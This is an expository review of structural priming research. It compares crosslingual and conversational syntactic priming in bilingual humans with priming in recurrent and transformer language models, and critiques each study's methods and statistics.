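People show priming across languages. In *Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?* (Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp, 2004), 24 Spanish-English bilinguals described cards to each other in a game. After hearing a Spanish sentence, participants tended to use the same kind of sentence to describe the next card in English. They used English passives considerably more often after a Spanish passive than after other sentences. Hartsuiker and colleagues proposed that bilinguals have a single representation of the passive, connected to the verbs of both languages.

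Priming across languages could also come from separate representations of a structure, one for each language, with a link between them. *Shared vs separate structural representations* (Ahn and Ferreira, 2023) points out that priming should then be weaker across languages than within one. Some studies have found this, and others have found equal priming. But participants in the usual experiment switch languages between prime and target, which might make the link unusually active and so increase priming across languages.

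Ahn and Ferreira therefore put primes and targets in separate blocks. In their second experiment, 40 Korean-English bilinguals first completed sentences that forced them to mention either the thing given or the recipient first, and later completed ones that allowed both orders. When the two blocks were in the same language, people put the thing first 73 per cent of the time after thing-first primes and 64 per cent after recipient-first primes. When the languages differed, the figures were 66 and 64 per cent. This suggests separate representations, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two priming effects was not significant (p = 0.10) and Korean primes had no reliable effect even on Korean targets.

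### Recurrent networks trained on Dutch and English

*Cross-language structural priming in recurrent neural network language models* (Frank, 2021) reported an early test with language models trained on ordinary text. Frank trained five LSTMs on about 17 million sentences, half Dutch and half English, in random order. He primed them as van Schijndel and Linzen had done, by updating the weights on one sentence, and restored the weights after each test.

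The sentences were garden paths such as "The wizard guards the king and the princess protects the prince". Until "protects", the wizard seems to be guarding the princess too. A comma before "and" makes this reading less likely, so "protects" should be more surprising without the comma. Frank found that leaving out the comma raised surprisal more after a prime with a comma than after a prime without one. This priming effect was highly reliable (b = 0.031) and only slightly weaker when prime and target were in different languages (b = −0.002 for the difference).

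However, the comma is the same symbol in Dutch and English. A network that had learned from the prime to predict a comma before a new clause could do so in either language. The networks also had a single vocabulary entry for any word spelled the same in both languages, so the experiment does not rule out shared tokens as the cause.

Frank had not yet compared the networks' predictions with human reading times. Xu and Zeng (2024) later studied Chinese learners of English, using a different ambiguity, in *Cross-linguistic syntactic priming as rational expectation for syntactic repetition*. They found priming between the two languages in self-paced reading. The priming was stronger when the primes came close together than when they were spread out, especially in people with better English.

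### Eight human experiments and seven transformers

In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) put the prime in the context window instead. They used the sentences from eight experiments, published in six papers between 2003 and 2022, that had all found crosslingual priming in people.

For datives, they calculated the PO target's share of the combined probability of the PO and DO targets, the same measure that Zhou, Frank and McCoy used. For example, if the PO and DO targets have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 after a PO prime, the PO share is 0.80. If the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02 after a DO prime, the PO share is 0.60, and the priming effect is 20 percentage points. They did the same for the other pairs of forms.

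The seven models were five sizes of XGLM, from 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of PolyLM, with 1.7 and 13 billion. The table shows how many had a significant effect in the same direction as in people. In the last four rows, Michaelov and colleagues swapped the prime and target languages, so there are no human results to compare with.

| Prime → target | Choice of form | People tested | Prime sentences | Models with priming (of 7) |
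|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch → English | PO or DO dative | 32 | 192 | 6 |
| English → Dutch | PO or DO dative | 32 | 192 | 7 |
| Dutch → English | "The nun's egg" or "the egg of the nun" | 24 | 192 | 7 |
| Spanish → English | Active or passive | 24 | 128 | 4 |
| German → English | PO or DO dative | 48 | 32 | 1 |
| English → German | PO or DO dative | 48 | 32 | 2 |
| Greek → English | Active or passive | 25 | 48 | 5 |
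| Polish → English | Active or passive | 24 | 64 | 4 |
| English → Dutch | "The nun's egg" or "the egg of the nun" | None | Swapped | 7 |
| English → Spanish | Active or passive | None | Swapped | 5 |
| English → Polish | Active or passive | None | Swapped | 1 |
| English → Greek | Active or passive | None | Swapped | 2 |

The Greek results show why the crosslingual test is stricter. Neither PolyLM model was intentionally trained on Greek, yet both showed priming from one Greek sentence to another. Michaelov and colleagues attribute this to the word "από" ("by"), which appears in every Greek passive they used. A model can learn to predict a repeated word without learning the language. Neither PolyLM model showed priming between Greek and English, where "από" can't repeat. All five XGLMs, which had learned Greek, showed priming from Greek to English.

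The weak results for German are harder to interpret. Helga Loebell and Kathryn Bock, who ran the original experiment, found only small effects in people and suggested that German restricts the PO form more than English does. But there were only 32 German or English primes, against 192 in each Dutch experiment, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Greek and Polish had few primes too. The number of models with significant priming therefore depends partly on the number of primes, not only on how well the models connect two languages.

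More models showed priming from Polish and Greek to English than in the reverse direction. But at least as many models showed priming from English to Dutch, German and Spanish as in the reverse direction, so English targets did not have a general advantage.

### Direction and size

All the significant effects had the same direction as in people, even for English to German, where the non-significant differences went both ways. Michaelov and colleagues did not compare the sizes of the effects. People in these experiments see a picture of the event, while the models receive only text, and a model's preference for one form may also reflect how common similar forms are in its other languages. The study therefore shows that a prime shifts the models' choices in the same direction as people's, but not whether the shifts are similar in size.

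In the published statistics for datives with Dutch targets, six of the seven models had a larger test statistic after Dutch primes than after English ones. In the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM, F was 386 after Dutch primes and 135 after English primes. The comparison is rough because F depends on how reliable a difference is as well as how large it is, but it suggests that repeated words or other features of a single language add a good deal to priming in these models. In the studies of people that Ahn and Ferreira cite, priming is less consistently stronger within a language than between languages.

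### Foreign text in the training data

Four of the five XGLMs were not meant to be trained on Dutch or Polish, yet all four showed priming between Dutch and English in at least one direction, and three showed it from Polish to English. The training data for other languages probably included some text in these two. Michaelov and colleagues ran language-identification software on a similar collection of text and estimated that the models had seen between 1.8 million and 153 million tokens of Dutch and between 1.5 million and 33 million of Polish. The higher Dutch estimate is only about 0.03 per cent of the training text.

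In *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-2 on Dutch for 500,000 steps and then on an equal mix of Dutch and English. Priming from Dutch to English datives increased significantly within 120 steps of the switch, after only 983,040 tokens of English.

This figure probably underestimates how much English the model needed. The model showed a slight priming effect before the switch, which Arnett and colleagues think came from English text in the Dutch data. If just 0.02 per cent of the 6 billion tokens in that data were English, the model had already seen 1.2 million English tokens. Still, the experiment makes contamination a plausible explanation for the XGLM results. It also means that researchers can't assume a model is new to a language just because its developers left that language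 out of the training data.

### Controlling the order of languages

Human priming is usually stronger from a person's first language to their second than the other way round. But in most of these experiments the second language is English, because researchers often recruit students in countries such as the Netherlands. The advantage could therefore come from English being the target language rather than from the order in which people learned the languages.

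In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained 16 small GPT-2 models on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Within each pair, each language came first in half of the models. Every model was first trained on about 1 billion tokens of its first language, then on either both languages or only the second.

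In the models whose training continued with both languages, priming from the first language to the second was significant for all five sets of sentences when English was the second language, but only for Dutch datives and Greek passives when English was the first. Priming ran from the first language to the second in both cases, so the order of learning can't explain the difference.

Arnett and colleagues suggest that English is a better target because it relies heavily on word order, whereas Polish and Greek use word endings to mark who did what. This doesn't explain the weaker results for Spanish passives and Dutch genitives as targets, since neither language marks subjects and objects on nouns. Another possible explanation is that the training data for the other languages contained some English. Before training on their second language began, models trained on Dutch had become better at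 predicting English than models trained on English had at predicting Dutch. Arnett and colleagues think the Dutch data contained more English than the English data contained Dutch. They therefore didn't fully control the amount of training in each language, and the extra English would help mainly when English was the target.

Copies of the models saved during training show when priming appears. One model that learned English first showed no priming to Dutch before its Dutch training began, but showed stable priming about 600 steps into that training, after 4.9 million Dutch tokens. In a model that learned Dutch first, priming appeared at about the same time as a jump in its score on BLiMP, a test of English grammar. Arnett and colleagues see this as a link between priming and knowledge of the second language. But a model improves at almost everything in a language when it starts training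 on it, so the timing alone can't show which kind of knowledge priming depends on.

Models that continued training on only the second language largely forgot the first, and their surprisal on it rose sharply. The Dutch and Spanish models still showed priming at the end of training, but the only Polish or Greek model to show it was the one that learned English before Polish. This difference may reflect the similarity of Dutch and Spanish to English. But the Dutch sentences were datives and genitives, while the others were active and passive sentences, so the fairest comparison is between Spanish, Polish and Greek.

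### Shared tokens, cognates and word order

Besides grammar, similar languages share cognates, which are related words such as Dutch "accepteren" and Spanish "aceptar" for "accept". A model may use the same tokens for parts of these words. Greek provides the best evidence that priming does not depend on shared tokens. Greek and English have different alphabets and hardly any tokens in common, yet the XGLMs showed priming from Greek to English, and Arnett and colleagues found it in both directions. Shared tokens may still strengthen the effect in other languages.

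Similar word order is a more serious alternative explanation. In both the English sentence "The thief is kicked by the athlete" and its Greek translation, the thief comes before the verb and the athlete comes after "by" ("από" in Greek). A model could show priming between the languages if it learned to repeat the order of word types or event roles, whatever the language.

Priming in people also depends partly on word order. In *Teasing apart the impact of different forms of overlap*, Garcia, Roeser and colleagues (2025) varied what Tagalog primes had in common with an English passive. They could do this because Tagalog puts the verb first and marks it to determine whether the agent or the patient (the one acted on) is the subject.

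- **Only the order of roles.** Tagalog primes mentioned the patient before the agent, but the agent was the subject. In 59 people, they raised the log odds of an English passive by 1.08, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.40 to 3.02, so there may have been no effect.
- **The order of roles and the subject.** The patient came first and was also the subject. In 57 people, the effect was 1.62 (0.22 to 3.35), which multiplies the odds of a passive by about five.
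- **Word order as well.** Indonesian passives also put the verb between the two nouns, as English does. They produced the strongest priming, in an experiment with 52 people.

The first two intervals overlap too much to show a clear difference on their own. The prime and target always showed the same action, which tends to strengthen priming. But the pattern suggests that roles, subjects and word order each contribute, so even in humans, crosslingual priming does not measure abstract syntax alone.

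The same Tagalog sentences would be a good test for a model trained on Tagalog and English. If verb-first primes made English passives more likely, the model could not simply be copying the sequence of word types. Researchers have already moved beyond European languages. In *Modeling Bilingual Sentence Processing*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that transformers reproduced priming between Chinese and English better than recurrent networks did.

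Michaelov and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model has separate representations of the Dutch and English PO dative, and learns from text that mixes the two languages that one tends to follow the other. This is less likely for the controlled models, because each stretch of their training text was in one language and, apart from contamination, never had a Dutch sentence followed by an English one. Priming in these models is therefore better evidence that the two representations overlap than priming in XGLM, whose training data may have included mixed text.

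### Word order inside a translating model

Intervening inside a model can test more directly whether it represents syntax separately from language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses this method to study translation, not priming, in mGPT, Aya Expanse and Llama 3 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

In one example, Llama 3 is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has reached "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" ("car"), because this adjective follows the noun in French. In a second prompt, it is translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first, so the next word should be "rode" ("red"). The researchers copied one layer's activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one and checked which word became most likely.

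| Layer copied | Most likely next word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and meaning |

At layer 14, the model was still producing French but had switched to Dutch word order. The study also tested the order of subject, verb and object, and the position of modal verbs such as "has to". Word order changed before language in eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, and both changed at the same layer in the ninth.

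The separate effect of word order was small. Copying a layer raised the average probability of the word that fit the new order but kept the old language and meaning by at most 0.10 (0.02 in mGPT). The test also measured only the next word. A signal that an adjective comes next would be enough to change "voiture" to "verte", even if the model did not represent the whole phrase. The result therefore supports a separation between word order and language more than one between abstract syntax and language.

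In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head had an especially strong influence on word order. The researchers replaced this head's output with its average output from translations into another language. The model's choice between noun and adjective changed more if that language had a different word order, while the language of the predicted word changed little. However, the effect on word order disappeared in both models when they were translating into German. Disabling the same head during crosslingual priming would show whether it matters there too. If priming fell while the model still predicted words in the right language, translation and priming would probably share part of their mechanism.

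The head's average outputs were no more similar for languages with the same word order than for languages with different ones. This counts against a simple shared code for word order, at least in that head. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), however, reports shared representations of concepts such as grammatical number across very different languages. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The two findings are compatible because languages can share a feature even if their activations as a whole differ considerably.

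## Priming in generated text and in direct comparison with people

In most of the priming studies described so far, researchers chose the target sentence in advance and calculated its probability, so the model generated no text. They also usually compared the results with published findings from people who had read or heard different sentences. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to address both limitations.

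### Agreement on single sentences

*Structural Priming in Humans and Large Language Models*, published in 2026 by Sinclair, Anastasia Klimovich-Gray and colleagues, directly compared priming in models and people. According to Pucci and colleagues' summary, models predicted people's priming less well when prime and target shared function words. This fits the earlier results for GPT-2 large, whose priming increased greatly when function words were repeated, although priming in people does not clearly depend on that repetition. When a pair shares function words, a model's score partly measures the repetition of "the" or "to", so it is a poor guide to how strongly the pair would prime a person.

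Pucci and colleagues also report that priming effects in people and models can differ in direction on individual items. In a 2024 University of Edinburgh seminar, *Are Language Models good models of human linguistic behaviour?*, Sinclair similarly distinguished between macro-level and micro-level differences in behaviour. An average can hide item-level differences. Suppose people show priming effects of 3 and −1 on two targets, while a model shows −1 and 3. Both average 1, so a study that compared only the averages would count this as a match, even though the model's effect is in the opposite direction to people's on both targets.

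Some disagreement between a model and people on single targets is inevitable, because human measurements are noisy. Suppose priming affects people equally on every target, but the true effect is only half as large as the standard error for one target. About 31 per cent of targets would then show an effect in the wrong direction by chance, and even a model that showed the right direction on every target would disagree with the human data on those. Researchers can check for this by splitting the participants into two groups and comparing their results. If the groups often disagree about single targets, a model's disagreement with them is weak evidence of a real difference between the model and people.

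### Priming in stories

Human priming may also depend on the context in which people read the sentences. In *Structural Priming in Narrative Contexts* (Guliaeva, Konopka and colleagues, 2026), 22 native English speakers read 80 short stories while the researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. Each seven-sentence story contained three dative primes, three fillers and a dative target. The target had either the same dative form as the primes or the other form.

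Guliaeva and colleagues examined the response to each of the two noun phrases after the target's verb. In a PO target such as "The nurse sent the letter to the lawyer", these are "the letter" and "the lawyer". Responses to primed and unprimed PO targets differed at the second noun phrase, over the centre and back of the scalp, between 100 and 420 milliseconds. DO targets showed no reliable difference. The researchers also ran an analysis restricted to the electrode regions identified in the 2026 comparison of people and models, which had used isolated pairs of sentences, and found no significant effect.

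These results are preliminary. If the stories were divided evenly among the four combinations of form and priming, each reader saw only 20 targets of each kind, and averaging 20 trials leaves more than a fifth of the random activity. So the study could have missed an effect on DO targets.

Even so, whether a model seems human-like can depend on which human study it is compared with. The models that Jumelet and colleagues tested showed stronger priming for DO datives, seemingly the opposite of the result from the stories. But when people described pictures in Bock's 1986 study, the two effects were almost equal, at 23 per cent for PO datives and 22 per cent for DO datives according to *The Effects of Animacy and Syntax on Priming*.

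### Letting a model finish the sentence

A model generates text by drawing each token from the same probabilities that researchers use to score a sentence, so generation is not a separate process in the way speaking is for people. But scoring covers only the sentences researchers choose, while generation shows whether a prime still has an effect when the model can continue in any way.

Pucci and colleagues tested seven models without instruction tuning: Phi-2, and a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, EuroLLM and Qwen3. The models had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each had to complete a sentence that began with a subject and a dative verb, in one of these settings:

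| Text before the unfinished sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| None | The student sent the … |
| Sentence without a dative | Roger is lucky. The student sent the … |
| Unrelated dative | … gave a toy to a man. The student sent the … |
| "Coherent" dative | … gave a toy to a man. The man sent the … |

The datives came from PrimeLM. The models wrote up to 40 tokens, and the researchers kept the first complete sentence. They compared how often a model produced a PO dative after an unrelated PO prime with how often it produced one in the baseline conditions, which were no prime, a sentence without a dative, and a DO prime. They did the same for DO datives.

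Without a prime, the models rarely produced datives, but they produced more prepositional-object (PO) datives than double-object (DO) ones. In all seven models, a matching prime increased the use of each form over the first two baselines. Matching primes also led to more datives of the same form than primes of the other form did. This last comparison matters most because any sentence about giving, whatever its form, might make another one more likely.

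However, a speaker who describes a picture chooses only the form of the sentence, while a model that continues "The student sent the" can also choose the event. A PO prime could therefore lead to more PO datives partly by making some events more likely, such as a thing going to a person. Asking a model that accepts images to describe Bock's pictures would fix the event in advance.

The statistical tests also treated every completion as independent, although many prompts shared templates, nouns and verbs. The results are therefore less certain than the p-values indicate, but they were in the same direction in seven models from four families.

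### Two ways to measure the increase

The larger absolute increase for PO datives, mentioned earlier, was only borderline significant in the comparison with primes of the other form, while the larger relative increase for DO datives was significant. The following invented figures show how both can be true:

| Form of completion | After a PO prime | After a DO prime | Absolute increase after matching prime | Relative increase |
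|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 50% |
| DO | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 100% |
| Other | 66% | 72% | | |

Human studies often leave out responses that are neither PO nor DO and compare the odds of PO over DO. Here those odds are 30/4, or 7.5, after a PO prime and 20/8, or 2.5, after a DO prime, so the prime changes them by a factor of 3. That factor is the product of the two relative increases, 1.5 and 2, and does not show which form contributed more. If only PO and DO responses were counted, the absolute increases would always be equal, so the difference in percentage points that Pucci and colleagues found could not appear.

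The larger relative increase for DO datives, which has been linked to the inverse frequency effect, is weak evidence for learning from prediction error because a rare form has more room for a large relative increase. A rate of 4 per cent can double or triple, while a rate of 60 per cent cannot.

Mistakes in labelling could also contribute. Pucci and colleagues trained a version of BERT to sort the completions into PO, DO and other sentences. It made no errors on test sentences from their own dataset, but did less well on 2,700 completions that people had labelled by hand, from three of the smaller models:

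| Model that wrote the completions | Correct among those labelled PO | PO datives found | Correct among those labelled DO | DO datives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72% | 73% | 83% | 59% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 50% | 54% | 85% | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 67% | 75% | 94% | 65% |

Overall accuracy was 86 to 90 per cent, but this mostly reflects the many completions that were not datives.

Suppose the true rates of both forms double from 10 to 20 per cent after a matching prime. Suppose the classifier finds 75 per cent of PO datives and 60 per cent of DO datives, and wrongly labels another 5 per cent of all completions as PO. The measured PO rate would then rise from 12.5 to 20 per cent (by 7.5 points, or 60 per cent), and the measured DO rate from 6 to 12 per cent (by 6 points, or 100 per cent). Two identical effects would thus produce the reported pattern. These error rates are close to those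 for Gemma 2 2B and Phi-2. Such errors probably don't explain the whole difference, since PO datives really were more common, but they make its size uncertain.

Labelling errors could even inflate the measured priming effect if they depend on the prime. For example, "The student sent the boy to the shop" contains "to" but no recipient. If the classifier labels such sentences as PO, and a PO prime makes "to" more likely, the measured effect would be too large. Labelling enough completions from every condition by hand would show whether this happens.

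### Repeated nouns and similar meanings

In the "coherent" condition, the unfinished sentence starts with a person from the prime, as in "… gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". This increased both DO and PO priming in all seven models, though the PO increase was not significant in Gemma 2 9B. Pucci and colleagues interpret the increases as an effect of semantic coherence.

But the condition also repeats a noun, and repeated nouns increased priming in GPT-2 large even without a connected story. Pucci and colleagues accept that they have not separated the two explanations. Starting the unfinished sentence with "He" would keep the connection without repeating the noun, while using "man" for a clearly different man would repeat the noun without the connection.

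Completions that matched the prime's structure also resembled the prime more in words and meaning than other completions did. For Phi-2 in the unrelated condition, average similarity in meaning was 0.36 for matching completions and 0.26 for others. A score for words and word sequences shared with the prime was 6.66 for matching completions and 4.27 for others, and the gap was wider in the coherent condition (10.09 and 5.05).

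Pucci and colleagues see this as a sign that structural priming and repetition of words and meanings may strengthen each other. But some of the similarity would arise anyway, because two PO datives usually share a preposition, and two datives of either form usually describe someone giving or sending something. Most of the other completions were not datives, so they would have less in common with the prime even if the model had not repeated anything. Comparing matching completions only with datives of the other form would be fairer.

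They also argue that the models did not simply copy the prime's sequence of parts of speech, because 74 per cent of the PO completions and 63 per cent of the DO completions were longer than the prime. The extra length does not rule out copying either, because a model could copy the sequence after the verb and then add a few words.

### GPT-4o in conversation with itself

Conversations allow researchers to look for longer-lasting effects. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025), Kandra, Demberg and Koller compared 650 human telephone calls from the Switchboard collection with conversations between copies of GPT-4o.

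They counted grammar rules instead of datives. A rule describes how a phrase divides into its immediate parts. In "The dog chased the cat", the sentence divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, each noun phrase into an article and a noun, and the verb phrase into a verb and a noun phrase. Counting rules distinguishes PO from DO datives, which use different rules for the verb phrase, and also covers many other structures.

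Kandra and colleagues created 17 versions of GPT-4o by giving each one different instructions about how to speak. Every version talked to every other about what makes a day good. They excluded 12 conversations that became repetitive, leaving 124. They split each conversation in half, omitting a small part in the middle. They then checked whether grammatical rules used by one speaker in the second half had been used by the other speaker in the first half, and made the same check against a speaker from an unrelated conversation.

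A rule was more likely to have appeared earlier in the same conversation than in an unrelated one. For a rule of average frequency, the odds were 1.22 times as high for GPT-4o (95 per cent interval about 1.09 to 1.36) and 1.26 times as high for people. The comparison used only the other speaker's rules, so GPT-4o's tendency to repeat itself cannot explain the result. The researchers also removed structures with identical words.

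The values 1.22 and 1.26 may be close partly by coincidence. The GPT-4o conversations all had the same topic, while the telephone calls covered many, so a shared topic could account for some of the similarity between human partners. The GPT-4o speakers also started with deliberately different styles, which gave them more room to adapt.

In both sets of conversations, the effect was larger for rarer rules. Kandra and colleagues attribute this to their yes-or-no measure, which records whether a rule appears but not how often. A very common rule appears in almost any half of a conversation, so using it more often does not raise a speaker's score. A larger effect for rare rules can therefore arise without an error signal.

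They also followed one pair of speakers through 506 conversations. The two gradually became more similar, with the largest change near the start. However, both speakers were GPT-4o, so each might have returned to the model's usual style as the text moved further from its instructions, rather than adapting to the other. This could explain the gradual change but not the main result, because a shared default style would also make unrelated conversations more similar. Pairing each speaker with other partners would show whether their styles become more similar even without talking to each other.

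Kandra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o adapts over long conversations because it can retain much more of the exact wording than people can, an advantage that Oh and Linzen also discuss. If so, the same process could produce both the immediate effect of a prime and the long-term adaptation, whereas people may use a different kind of memory for each.

### Model replies in place of human ones

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compared models' replies with what a person had said at the same point in a conversation. It used material from a study by Terra Blevins and colleagues, who had models replace one speaker's turns in 707 conversations, from the sixth turn onwards. The turn just before each reply always came from a person.

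The study covers 16 Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Eight were only pretrained, and the other eight were instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Eberstadt calculated how often each model's 1,901 replies reused grammar rules from the previous turn. The table shows the odds ratios for reusing a rule in three comparisons.

| Comparison | Pretrained models | Instruction-tuned models |
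|---|---|---|
| Model's reply against the human reply | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| The same, adjusted for the number of different rules in each reply | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Model's reply compared with the real previous turn, against an unrelated turn | 3.0 to 4.3 | 2.0 to 3.2 |

Before adjusting for the number of different rules in a reply, instruction-tuned models repeat people's syntax more than other people do. Their replies contain more different rules, which gives them more chances to match the previous turn by accident. In pretrained models, doubling the number of different rules in a reply roughly quadrupled the odds that it contained a given rule. After adjustment, the order reversed, and three of the instruction-tuned models no longer differed detectably from people.

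The better comparison depends on the question. A user sees the whole reply, so the unadjusted figures show how similar the reply is to what the user wrote. The adjusted figures come closer to measuring a tendency to reuse structure. However, the number of rules is part of the model's response, and the models' replies were limited to 40 tokens, while people's were not. Eberstadt therefore treats the adjusted comparison as a description, not as an estimate of the effect of instruction tuning.

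The comparison with unrelated turns does not separate the effect of priming from that of topic, because a reply shares a topic with the real previous turn. A reply to a question about train times, for example, is likely to contain times and places and the structures that usually express them. The study also measures how much more the models' replies overlap with the real turn than with an unrelated one, but does not measure the same difference for human replies. That would be the most useful human comparison, because the topic would affect both differences, so comparing them would show more clearly whether models reuse structure more than people do.

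All 16 models' replies were also closer to the previous turn in words and meaning than the human replies were, which makes it harder to treat the overlap in grammar as a separate effect. The human replies are an imperfect standard because the conversations came from websites for people learning English and may be tidier than spontaneous speech.

### Repetition, imitation and priming

A reply can reuse a structure because it repeats words, because the speaker chooses to copy a style, or because of priming, which requires neither. In scoring studies, researchers can prevent repetition by writing targets that share no words with the primes. In generated text, they can't control which words the model produces, but they can borrow PrimeLM's method and pair PO primes that contain "for" with verbs that take "to". If the primes still increased PO completions, repetition of the preposition could not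 explain the increase.

Imitation is harder to rule out in transformers than in people. People may adopt a partner's way of speaking to be understood or to be liked, but Bock's memory-test cover story and the results from people with amnesia both count against deliberate copying as the cause of priming. A transformer, however, can still access any prime in its context.

Kandra and colleagues avoid the words "priming" and "alignment" for GPT-4o. They argue that it has no explicit model of its partner's language and makes no conscious decision to adapt, but their experiment tested neither claim. A chat model can imitate someone without a conscious decision. It can write in a requested style, and a conversation may have the same effect as such a request. Researchers could test this by instructing GPT-4o to keep its own style whatever its partner does. If the adaptation disappeared, it would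 resemble deliberate imitation more than human priming, which happens largely without awareness.

A model without instruction tuning could treat two unconnected sentences in a row as a list of examples, which another sentence of the same form would sensibly continue. It could do this without showing anything like the priming that affects people in ordinary reading. The 80 stories from Guliaeva and colleagues would be a better test because the repeated datives are part of a connected text. People have already read the same stories, so researchers could also compare the model's results with theirs for each target.
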